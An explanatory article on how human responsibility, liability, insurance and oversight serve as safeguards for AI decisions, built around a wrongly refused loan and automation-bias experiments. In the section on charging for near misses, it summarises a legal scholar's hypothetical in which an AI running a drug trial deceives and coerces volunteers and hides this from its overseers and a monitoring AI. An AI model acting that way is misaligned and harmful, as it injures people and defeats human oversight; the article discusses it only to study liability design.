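# Human responsibility and accountability as a safeguard for AI decisions

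## What does it mean to answer for a decision made by AI?

Human accountability for AI decisions is the practice of making people or organisations answer for what an AI system recommends or does. Banks, employers, hospitals and police forces use such systems to assess applications, rank candidates and allocate care, and a wrong output can deprive someone of a loan or a job, or do worse harm. Technical safeguards, such as training, testing, restricted permissions, filters and automatic monitoring, apply to the system itself. Accountability applies to the people around it, for example by requiring an employee to sign the decision, a company to pay for the damage or an official to give reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act already makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems.

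### A refused loan

Suppose a bank buys an AI system to assess loan applications. The company that built the system is the developer, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. The bank assigns an employee to watch the system's outputs and correct or stop them, which makes him the overseer. A woman applies for a loan to open a shop, and the system recommends refusal. The overseer reads the recommendation and confirms it. Months later, the bank discovers that she had met its lending criteria, but by then she has lost the lease on the shop.

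Asking who is responsible for the refusal combines at least five questions. The easiest is who caused it. The employee did, by confirming it, but so did the engineers who chose the system's data and the manager who bought the system. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson starts from the usual test, which counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. He adjusts this test for organisations because one person can easily stand in for another. The employee could say that any colleague would also have confirmed the refusal, but each colleague could say the same, and then nobody would count as a cause. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it.

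Passing this test does little to establish that someone deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame for it.

A person is answerable for a decision when others can rightly demand their reasons for it, whether or not blame follows. Baum and colleagues sort the replies such a person can give. The bank might justify the refusal by saying that the application left out part of her income, so refusing was correct given the documents it had. It might instead offer an excuse, admitting the mistake but arguing that blame would be unfair, perhaps because nobody could reasonably have spotted the error. It might deny that the refusal caused her loss, or argue that its role didn't require it to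 guard against that loss. If none of these replies holds up, it can acknowledge the wrong and apologise. Blame becomes possible once justification and excuse have both failed.

Blameworthiness means deserving blame, and philosophers usually attach two conditions to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces both to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the act originate in the person and be up to them, without outside compulsion. The knowledge (or epistemic) condition requires that the person be aware of what they are doing or bringing about.

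Whether the employee had control depends on details the story hasn't given, such as whether he had the authority to overrule the system and the time to read the file. He may say he had no choice, but Thompson observes that officials who say this rarely mean it literally. They mean that they did not choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. They are still responsible for choosing among those options. If the employee could have passed the file to a senior colleague, he can be judged for not doing so, even if he had no power to approve the loan himself.

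Knowledge is harder to judge, because ignorance is only sometimes an excuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a pilot who starts her take-off without realising that the gust lock, a device that should be off before flight, is still engaged. She is to blame if her ignorance is her own fault. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for following blame back from a harmful act to an earlier failure. An employee who never opened the applicant's payslips is in the same position as the pilot. Executives can be too, and Thompson requires fairly little foresight to hold them responsible. A manager need not have foreseen this particular refusal, as long as he should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely.

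Philosophers disagree about how far back the tracing must go. Gideon Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy hold that it must end at a moment when the person acted despite consciously believing it was wrong. On their view, the employee is to blame only if at some point he thought "I ought to open this file" and skipped it. Such moments are rare or very hard to detect, so these philosophers conclude that much everyday blame is unfounded. Their opponents require less, such as a background belief that the act was wrong, or the capacity to have realised that it was. An employee who skims files out of habit may deserve blame only on these looser views. When nobody meets both conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

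Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) distinguish the accountable party, who answers for the harm, from the liable party, who compensates for it. These are often the same party, but not always. Under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, the bank could owe the applicant money even if nobody there did anything blameworthy. Cooper and colleagues favour such rules for harms with many contributors, arguing that they shift the cost of bad luck from the victim to whoever was best placed to prevent it.

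Forward-looking responsibility, unlike the kind discussed so far, is a duty to prevent harm, and it exists before anyone applies for a loan. Baum and colleagues tie it to people's roles. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against harm during the operation. By the same reasoning, the bank had to test the system before relying on it, and the employee had to read what he signed. Baum and colleagues also adopt the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what people can later be judged for depends on what they had a duty to guard against. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze extends forward-looking responsibility to the aftermath of harm. When a child does damage, the parents explain, apologise and put things right, even though nobody blames them as if they had done it themselves. Goetze thinks developers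 and deployers owe the same for their systems.

Other writers define these terms differently. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reports that the literature treats many of them as synonyms for accountability or as dimensions of it. The political scientist Melvin Dubnick uses "blameworthiness" for the position of someone, such as a military commander, who must answer because of their status, whereas most philosophers would require a personal fault.

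### Accountability as a relationship

The term "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, follows other scholars in tracing it to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they owned. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens writes that it has since become one of those "golden concepts that no one can be against", and correspondingly vague. French, German and Dutch have no exact equivalent that separates it from responsibility. To make the term more precise, he proposed a narrow definition that lets an observer check whether accountability exists in a given case, and much later work on AI has borrowed it.

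On this definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor, which can be an organization or a person, and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a manager or a journalist. If the refused applicant complains to an ombudsman, an official who investigates such complaints, the bank is the actor and the ombudsman is the forum. The bank is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, and an explanation it was free to withhold would not count. The ombudsman can then ask whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. After that, the ombudsman judges the refusal and may find it sound or condemn it. Finally, the bank may face consequences.

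Scholars disagree about that last element. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that the exchange is only a non-committal supply of information unless consequences are possible, even if none follow. He avoids the word "sanction" because it sounds too formal and would exclude the many ombudsmen who obtain redress without the power to impose one. It also suggests that forums only find fault, when they often approve of what an actor has done and may even reward it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) keeps the word and adds a further stage, in which the judgment leads to updates to the AI system. In the loan case, that would mean correcting whatever produced the wrong recommendation so that the next applicant gets a better one. Kun regards such updates as the purpose of accountability, and reward and punishment as the means.

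The definition excludes some practices that are often mistaken for accountability. A bank that publishes its refusal rates is transparent, and a forum may need those figures, but publishing them does not by itself oblige anyone to answer questions. Inviting customers to comment on a planned system is participation, which happens before the decision and in which nobody is judged or faces consequences.

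A single refusal can also involve several of these relationships at once. The employee answers to his manager, the bank to its regulator, and the developer to the bank under their contract. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) draws on Bovens to reject the idea that accountability is a substance left over for the human once a machine has done the rest. The authority to approve a decision is also separate from accountability for it. A person can have that authority but little information, or can answer for a process whose design they have no power to change.

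### Three positions for a person

The employee in the example approves each decision before it takes effect, which engineers call "human in the loop". The bank could instead let the system decide while someone watches and can step in ("human on the loop"). Or people could do most of their work beforehand by setting the system's rules, which Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight. In their account, a person specifies the system's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it must weigh and when it must hand a case to a human, then inspects the results and revises the rules. For example, a bank's credit committee might let the system approve small loans unaided but require it to refer every applicant without a credit history to an employee.

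People in these positions differ considerably in what they control and what they know. The employee who approves each case has the applicant's file in front of him and can change the outcome for her. Someone monitoring thousands of decisions may notice that refusals in one district have doubled and halt the system, but will probably never see her name. The committee influences every decision without knowing any of the applicants.

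Baum and colleagues think a bank should combine the positions, since rules made in advance can determine when a person steps in during operation. They also warn that each position can exist only on paper. For example, an employee assigned to oversee decisions may not be providing any oversight if they have only forty seconds per file.

### From a training slide to four barriers

People who argue for keeping a person in the decision often cite a photograph of a typed page, said to be from an internal IBM training course in 1979. According to the page, a computer can never be held accountable, and therefore "a computer must never make a management decision". In *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison collected what is known about the page's origin. Someone found it among their father's work papers, and a picture of it seems to have first appeared online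 in February 2017. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivist searched for the presentation but could not find it. The 1979 date therefore depends on the account of the person who posted the picture, and the page is weak evidence of what IBM's policy was.

The argument omits the premise that only someone who can be made to answer for such decisions should take them. Goetze gives a reason to accept this premise. An applicant refused by a human adviser can ask why, point out something the adviser overlooked, and complain to a supervisor or regulator, whereas a computer processes only the inputs its designers provided for. This contrast is weaker now that language models accept almost any input and produce reasons on request. Consequences are the greater obstacle to holding an AI accountable. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with AI practitioners, describes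 accountability aimed at an AI agent as incomplete, because the agent cannot understand, experience or internalise the consequences.

The bank in the example seems to respect the 1979 rule, since a person confirmed the refusal. But putting a person in the chain does not show which person should answer for the decision. Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. He rejected the two usual answers, which assign responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and how freely they acted.

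Thompson later conceded in *Designing Responsibility* that giving each person their share of blame may not account for all the harm, because the harm done by a large organisation can exceed the sum of the individual faults. He proposed naming particular people in advance to monitor the organisation's structure and correct it or recommend changes, so that it is clear whom to blame if they neglect the task. He noted the irony that this adds to the number of people who share responsibility.

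In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists several causes, including software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to place the blame on any single person.

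In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "many hands" as the first of four barriers to accountability in computing. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since updated all four for machine learning, and each applies to the refused loan. The many hands now include whoever framed the prediction task, whoever collected the data, and often a separate company that trained the general-purpose model the developer built on. Tracing a harm through all these contributors is laborious, but Cooper and colleagues see it as a technical problem that people can solve.

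Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard that nobody has to answer for. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because every such system has an error rate. If the loan system is right 94 times in 100, the developer can describe the applicant's refusal as one of the six expected errors. Another barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. An employee does this by telling the applicant that the system refused her, and a developer does it by pointing to the error rate as though nobody had decided to accept it.

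The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products, but their terms of use disclaim responsibility for harm. Some also cite trade secrecy to deny access to independent auditors. A bank that relies on such software may be unable to explain why it turned down an applicant.

The practitioners interviewed for *No One to Blame* describe much the same obstacles thirty years later. "It is difficult to point the finger at someone", one AI engineer said. The practitioners also name two obstacles that Nissenbaum did not list separately: the systems are opaque, and they change faster than the procedures meant to hold someone to account.

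None of the barriers is a fixed property of software, and Cooper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers resisted them. When algorithms turned out to discriminate unfairly, most computer scientists attributed it to biased or unbalanced training data and came to expect developers to correct for it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an inherent feature of statistics.

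## How could making people answerable make AI decisions safer?

A bank that has to answer for its refusals may make fewer wrong ones. Fear of consequences can lead it to take precautions, and employees who expect questions may check files more closely. Giving reasons can expose an error, and complaints can reveal faults that the bank then corrects. When a refusal is still wrong, compensation can repair part of the harm. Each of these five effects depends on a condition that can be missing even when the bank meets every formal requirement of accountability.

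### Five routes and what each one needs

Fear of consequences makes decisions safer only when people expect to face those consequences and can do something to avoid them. A bank that owes money for every wrongful refusal has a reason to test its AI system or hire more reviewers. An employee who has forty seconds to review each file may be just as afraid, but has no useful way to act on that fear. The consequences also have to be tied to the harm. If managers reprimand employees for approving loans that default, but never for turning away good applicants, fear will produce more wrongful refusals.

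If an employee knows that someone may later ask why he confirmed a refusal, he has a reason to open the payslips. He must know this before he decides, because a question he didn't expect cannot change how carefully he read the file. The questioner must also be able to tell a careful review from a careless one. If he is questioned only when he overrules the system, his safest course is to agree with it. The next section describes experiments that test whether and how much more closely reviewers check when they expect to be questioned.

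An employee who has to write down the reasons for a decision made with an AI system may find a mistake in it. For example, to write that an applicant's income is too low, he has to look up her income, and he may notice that the system left part of it out. The written reason also gives the applicant something specific to dispute. This only works if the stated reason is the real basis of the decision and somebody compares it with the facts, which an employee hasn't done if he just pastes in a fluent explanation from a language model.

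Complaints may correct individual refusals and also reveal faults in the system. For example, ten complaints from self-employed applicants may show that the system misreads their accounts. For this to happen, applicants have to suspect that something went wrong and have somewhere to complain, and their complaints must reach a person who can change the system. If the staff who handle complaints can reverse refusals but never contact the developer, the system will keep making the same error.

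Compensation comes too late to prevent the refusal, but it reduces the remaining harm if the victim comes forward, the bank can pay, and money can make good the loss. The applicant who lost her lease could perhaps rent another shop, but no payment can make good the death of a patient after a wrong medical recommendation.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Economists have studied in most detail how fear of consequences leads people to take precautions, and politicians now rely on this effect. Wright (2026) reports in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* that Scott Bessent, who holds that post, told a congressional committee in September 2026 that making AI's creators liable was the best guarantee of safety.

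The best-known rule for deciding how much precaution to require comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). The American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault because nobody was on board when the barge broke loose and sank. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under this rule, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution when B is less than P × L.

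The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that precautions seldom remove a risk entirely. P should therefore be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the one modern economists use, which compares the cost of each additional precaution with the additional harm it prevents.

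The refused loan can illustrate this with invented figures. Suppose that 2% of applications end in a wrongful refusal and that each wrongful refusal does 1,000 euros of harm. The expected harm is 20 euros per application. If an employee checks each recommendation, which costs 5 euros, the rate falls to 0.5% and the expected harm falls to 5 euros. The check prevents 15 euros of expected harm for 5 euros, so a bank that skips it is negligent under the Hand rule. A second check that costs another 5 euros and lowers the rate to 0.2% would prevent only 3 euros of expected harm, so the bank may reasonably skip it.

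Whether the bank runs the first check depends on how much of the harm it pays for. Suppose it is strictly liable, but only some of the wrongly refused applicants get compensation.

| Share of wrongful refusals the bank pays for | Bank's cost per application without the check | Bank's cost per application with the check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 euros | 10 euros |
| Half | 10 euros | 7.50 euros |
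| One in three | 6.67 euros | 6.67 euros |
| One in five | 4 euros | 6 euros |

A bank will run the check if it has to pay for every wrongful refusal. If it pays for fewer than a third of them, it will save money by skipping the check, even though the total benefit to everyone is three times what the check costs.

Under a fault-based rule, the bank owes nothing once it has taken reasonable care. Checking therefore also frees it from paying for the errors that remain, so it would check as long as it expected to pay in more than a quarter of cases. But applicants still bear 5 euros of expected harm per application. Weil calls such remaining dangers "reasonable risks" and argues that companies will create too many of them if they do not pay for them. Suppose the AI system, before counting the check, saves the bank 8 euros per application compared with a slower process that makes no wrongful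 refusals. A bank that pays only the 5 euros for the check gains 3 euros per application and uses the system. A strictly liable bank would also pay 5 euros for the remaining harm, bringing its costs to 10 euros, so it would keep the slower process.

A court could in theory ask whether using the system at all was reasonable, but Weil observes that courts rarely do. In a car accident case, for example, they ask how carefully someone drove, but hardly ever whether the trip was worth taking or whether a smaller car would have been enough. For AI, the corresponding questions are how many decisions to automate and whether a simpler system would have been safer.

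William Landes and Richard Posner, two leading defenders of the Hand rule, argue that strict liability encourages potential victims to take too many risks, because someone else will pay. Weil partly agrees and would keep the fault-based rule where the two sides deal with each other voluntarily, as a borrower and a bank do. That exception is less persuasive when a loan applicant can't learn the bank's error rate before applying. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

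### Courts or regulators

A government could also require the check by law and punish any bank that skips it, without waiting for a wrongful refusal. The economist Steven Shavell gave four considerations for choosing between such regulation and liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability is better when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, since they can then choose their own precautions. It also tends to be cheaper to administer, because courts act only after harm has occurred. Regulation is better when companies could not pay for the harm they do or would probably escape a lawsuit.

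The loan example shows why knowledge matters. Suppose the 5-euro check saves 15 euros at one bank but only 3 euros at another, which handles simpler loans. A regulator who cannot tell the banks apart must either impose a wasteful check on the second or excuse the first from a useful one. If the banks were strictly liable and actually paid for the harm they caused, only the first would have reason to run the check. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) concludes that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk appropriately by itself, and that using both is generally better.

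Shavell's considerations conflict for the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier AI. The developers know far more than any agency, which favours liability. But some possible harms are so large that no company could pay for them, which favours regulation.

### Victims who never sue and firms that cannot pay

Deterrence fails when the person who caused the harm never faces a claim. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. Automated decisions are especially prone to it because victims may not know they have been wronged. A customer whom a bank wrongly turns down gets the same letter as one it rightly turns down. Even if she suspects a mistake, a lawsuit over 1,000 euros may cost more than it recovers.

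If only one victim in five obtains compensation, the bank in the table will skip the check. A court could restore the incentive by awarding each successful claimant five times her loss, but it would have to estimate how many victims never came forward. If no victims come forward, this method fails, and the practical remedy is to find the errors another way, such as by having an auditor re-examine a sample of refusals.

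A second failure occurs when the victim wins but the company cannot pay. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects precautions. Suppose a small developer has 1 million euros in assets and its software could do 10 million euros of damage. Spending 50,000 euros would lower the chance of this by one percentage point, preventing 100,000 euros of expected harm. But the developer can lose no more than its 1 million, so the precaution would reduce its expected loss by only 10,000 euros, and it has no financial reason to act. Such firms also take on too much risky activity, as Shavell (2005) explains in an analysis of laws that require minimum assets or liability insurance.

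The number of AI companies in this position depends on the size of the disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered a liability of $20 billion because that is about the most coverage a company can buy commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it. Based on their finances in mid-2025, startups such as Mistral and Cohere could not, and Trout thought Anthropic and OpenAI might survive only by raising money from investors. Those finances change quickly, and Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public.

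Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expected the industry's main problem to be inability to pay, but concluded that it was not. He suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders distort their decisions more. He is guessing about two people, but if he is right, the case for relying on damages alone is weaker, because even companies that can pay may not respond to the prospect of paying.

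Some disasters would be too large for any lawsuit to remedy, because the award would bankrupt the company or the courts might no longer be functioning. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that thinks only about what it could be made to pay will therefore treat a $1 trillion disaster much like one just large enough to bankrupt it.

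### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

Weil has proposed a way to make developers pay for such risks in advance. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) describes an AI system assigned to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

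The harm is limited, but Weil argues that the people who deployed the system could not have been confident that it would be. They did not expect the system to deceive anyone, so they had no grounds for expecting its deception to stop at a clinical trial. Weil wants the court to estimate the chance that deploying the system would have led to a catastrophe and to charge for that risk through punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation.

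In his example, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deployment carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Dividing that among the participants gives each a further $20 million. This extra money, which has little to do with what the participants lost, is meant to make the next developer take the catastrophic risk into account while there is still a solvent company to pay damages and a working court to award them.

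American law is an obstacle because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that greatly exceed the compensation. The punitive award in the example is 200 times the compensation. Weil replies that state courts have the power to change these rules and that legislators could do so sooner. Speed matters because developers have to expect to pay before they make their decisions.

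Critics can also object that the 0.2% is a guess. If the jury had chosen 0.02%, the award would have fallen from $2 billion to $200 million, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show which figure is better. Weil concedes this but argues that every policy on catastrophic risk relies on an estimate like this, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be. A jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. That is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it does not make the jury's number more reliable.

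A more serious difficulty is that the proposal depends on near misses. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that it would not work for dangers that give no warning. It is also weaker where warnings are uncertain. A developer that saw a one-in-ten chance of a failure like the clinical trial would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless the court raised the award to account for those odds.

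Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. They could train a system to behave well in clinical trials while leaving whatever made it deceptive in place. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a discussion of the proposal, Weil agrees that this is a danger. He would set damages according to how closely the two risks are correlated, so that a company pays most for the kinds of failure whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A court would then need to know a good deal about the causes of AI misbehaviour.

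Weil lists problems that no form of liability would solve. Nobody could sue a developer for publishing methods that helped its rivals catch up and so pushed the whole industry to be less careful. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and governments that use AI are often immune from lawsuits. Safety research is also a public good, which companies underfund because their competitors can use the results for free, so he suggests supporting it with prizes and subsidies.

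### Insurance before deployment

The other part of Weil's plan is compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising as systems become more dangerous. To deploy a system, a developer would have to persuade an insurer that the system was safe enough to cover at an affordable price, or persuade investors to put up the money themselves. The developer would face a cost at release instead of after an accident, and someone less enthusiastic about the product than the developer would have examined the risk.

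Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it by inspecting their customers, setting prices according to risk, making customers bear part of each loss and refusing cover to those who ignore safety standards. Trout argues that whether these measures outweigh the moral hazard depends on how a government designs the insurance requirement. If it made many AI companies buy small policies, insurers would exclude the catastrophic risks and do little to study the rest, while the largest companies would cover themselves through insurance subsidiaries.

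Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to insure, for perhaps $2 billion or more each, against named catastrophes that the policy could not exclude. He would not let them insure through their own subsidiaries. Insurers told him that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the amount insured, but he expects the ordinary market to fail much beyond $500 million. He prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, like the one nuclear plant operators formed. Members of a mutual share the losses, so they have reason to watch one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual for frontier developers, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

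Insurers may not be able to set a sensible price. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied insurance against cyberattacks, expect insurers to struggle to distinguish safe AI companies from unsafe ones. Trout replies that even crude prices based on a company's size and customers would discourage companies from expanding too fast, and that insurers can demand particular protections without pricing them exactly. He looked at other catastrophes and found that insurers have managed nuclear accidents fairly well, but that terrorism before 2001 and business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic took them by surprise. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Without such a requirement, insurers are withdrawing from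 AI, as Allen (2026) describes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

The two halves of Weil's plan also conflict, because large and unpredictable punitive awards make insurers less willing to offer cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) therefore lists limiting or banning such awards as one way to make AI liability easier to insure, while noting that Weil wants to expand them.

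A similar disagreement concerns the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to insure up to the cap. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have suggested it as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout is less worried about a cap, provided it is high, because he thinks that beyond a certain level of damage, larger possible losses do little to make companies more careful. The choice depends partly on whether liability is meant more to compensate victims or to prevent harm, since a cap helps to guarantee that victims receive something but removes any financial reason to prevent harm above it.

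### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

All these rules still need someone to pay. In *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay, it will take the precaution, and society gets the safety for the least money. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranks Calabresi's book as the most important on tort theory in fifty years.

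In the loan example, the bank's check costs 5 euros per application. Suppose the developer could reduce errors by the same amount by correcting the software once, for 100,000 euros, and that banks use the software for a million applications. The correction would cost 10 cents per application, so the developer can prevent the errors far more cheaply than the banks can. In principle, making the banks liable would work just as well, because they could pay the developer to make the correction. In practice, a bank may not know that the fault exists, and a hundred banks may each wait for another to pay.

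It is easy to hold the wrong party liable. In *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, Segal (2026) argues that a loan officer or doctor often looks like the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, because they were the last person who could have stopped it. But the officer sees one applicant at a time and doesn't control the model or its data. Segal would place liability on whoever can best observe and manage the risk across all cases, judging by control over the training data, the model's design and the monitoring of results. Sometimes that is the developer, and sometimes it is the bank. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that American law has not settled the question. A later section covers the existing rules.

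Uncertainty about who will be held liable can reduce safety. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa analyse accidents that either of two parties could prevent when neither knows the other's costs. Neither can predict whom a court will hold liable, and each party's care reduces the risk of liability for both, so both take too little care.

The party that could prevent a harm most cheaply may also deserve no blame. The developer might be best placed to correct a fault that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen. It would then not meet the knowledge condition for blameworthiness, but it could still owe the applicant money. Or suppose the employee deliberately refuses applicants from a neighbourhood he dislikes, and the developer could have stopped him for a few cents by requiring a second signature. Making the developer pay might be the cheapest way to protect the next applicant,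 but the employee would still be the one to blame.

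## Do people check AI better when they must answer for the result?

An employee who checks an AI system's recommendations is useful as a safeguard only if he catches the wrong ones. In the 1990s, psychologists began to measure how well people check automated aids, mostly in simulated cockpits. They found that people often follow an aid without checking it and miss problems that it does not flag, a tendency they named automation bias. Experiments on whether making people answer for their decisions reduces this bias have had mixed results, and some kinds of accountability give people a reason to check less.

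### How well people check

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students did some of the work of flying an aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. During the session, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required them to press a button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

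The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which students could have caught by checking the gauges or the map, but they followed 3.92 of them on average. Following a wrong instruction is a commission error, and only one student made none.

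Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. They got about eleven more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer right on the twelve that it got wrong. But a student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' own checking added almost nothing. If a bank keeps an employee in loan decisions mainly to catch the system's errors, it is relying on that employee for the task these students did worst.

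Professionals make such errors too. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, banking and human resources professionals overseeing an AI system were as likely to follow its recommendations when it was discriminatory as when it was fair.

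*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "synergy" for the most demanding standard of oversight, in which a person and an AI system together outperform either alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt where the AI was more accurate. This is a problem for oversight, since organisations often adopt an AI system because it is more accurate than their staff.

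Skitka also tested some common remedies on 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither the order to verify, nor the prompt, nor a second person reduced either kind of error. Explaining automation bias to the students reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. If bank employees behave similarly, a rule that they must check every recommendation will change little by itself.

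In the first experiment, students who believed that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. If that belief caused the errors, giving the responsibility back to people might prevent some of them. But the students who checked least may have adopted the belief because it suited them.

### Laws that rely on a person's check

Governments have nevertheless made human review a central protection. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts that call for it. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that staff must keep their discretion, including all ten documents about controversial American tools that score families or criminal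 defendants. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". They suggest that the reviewer should have the authority to overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh all other relevant information, but none defines the term precisely.

Green's first criticism is that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Reviewers with real discretion often use it badly, either trusting the system too much or overruling it too often. Police officers in London using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrule recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the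 system's recommendations to reviewers doesn't reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green also argues that the policies create a false sense of security, because they let agencies adopt systems that nobody would trust to decide alone. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a court has no reason to use a score that changes none. He adds that the policies let agencies and vendors shift blame onto front-line staff.

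Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval. Unlike a reviewer, who answers for one case at a time, the agency's leaders would therefore have to answer for the whole system before it affected anyone.

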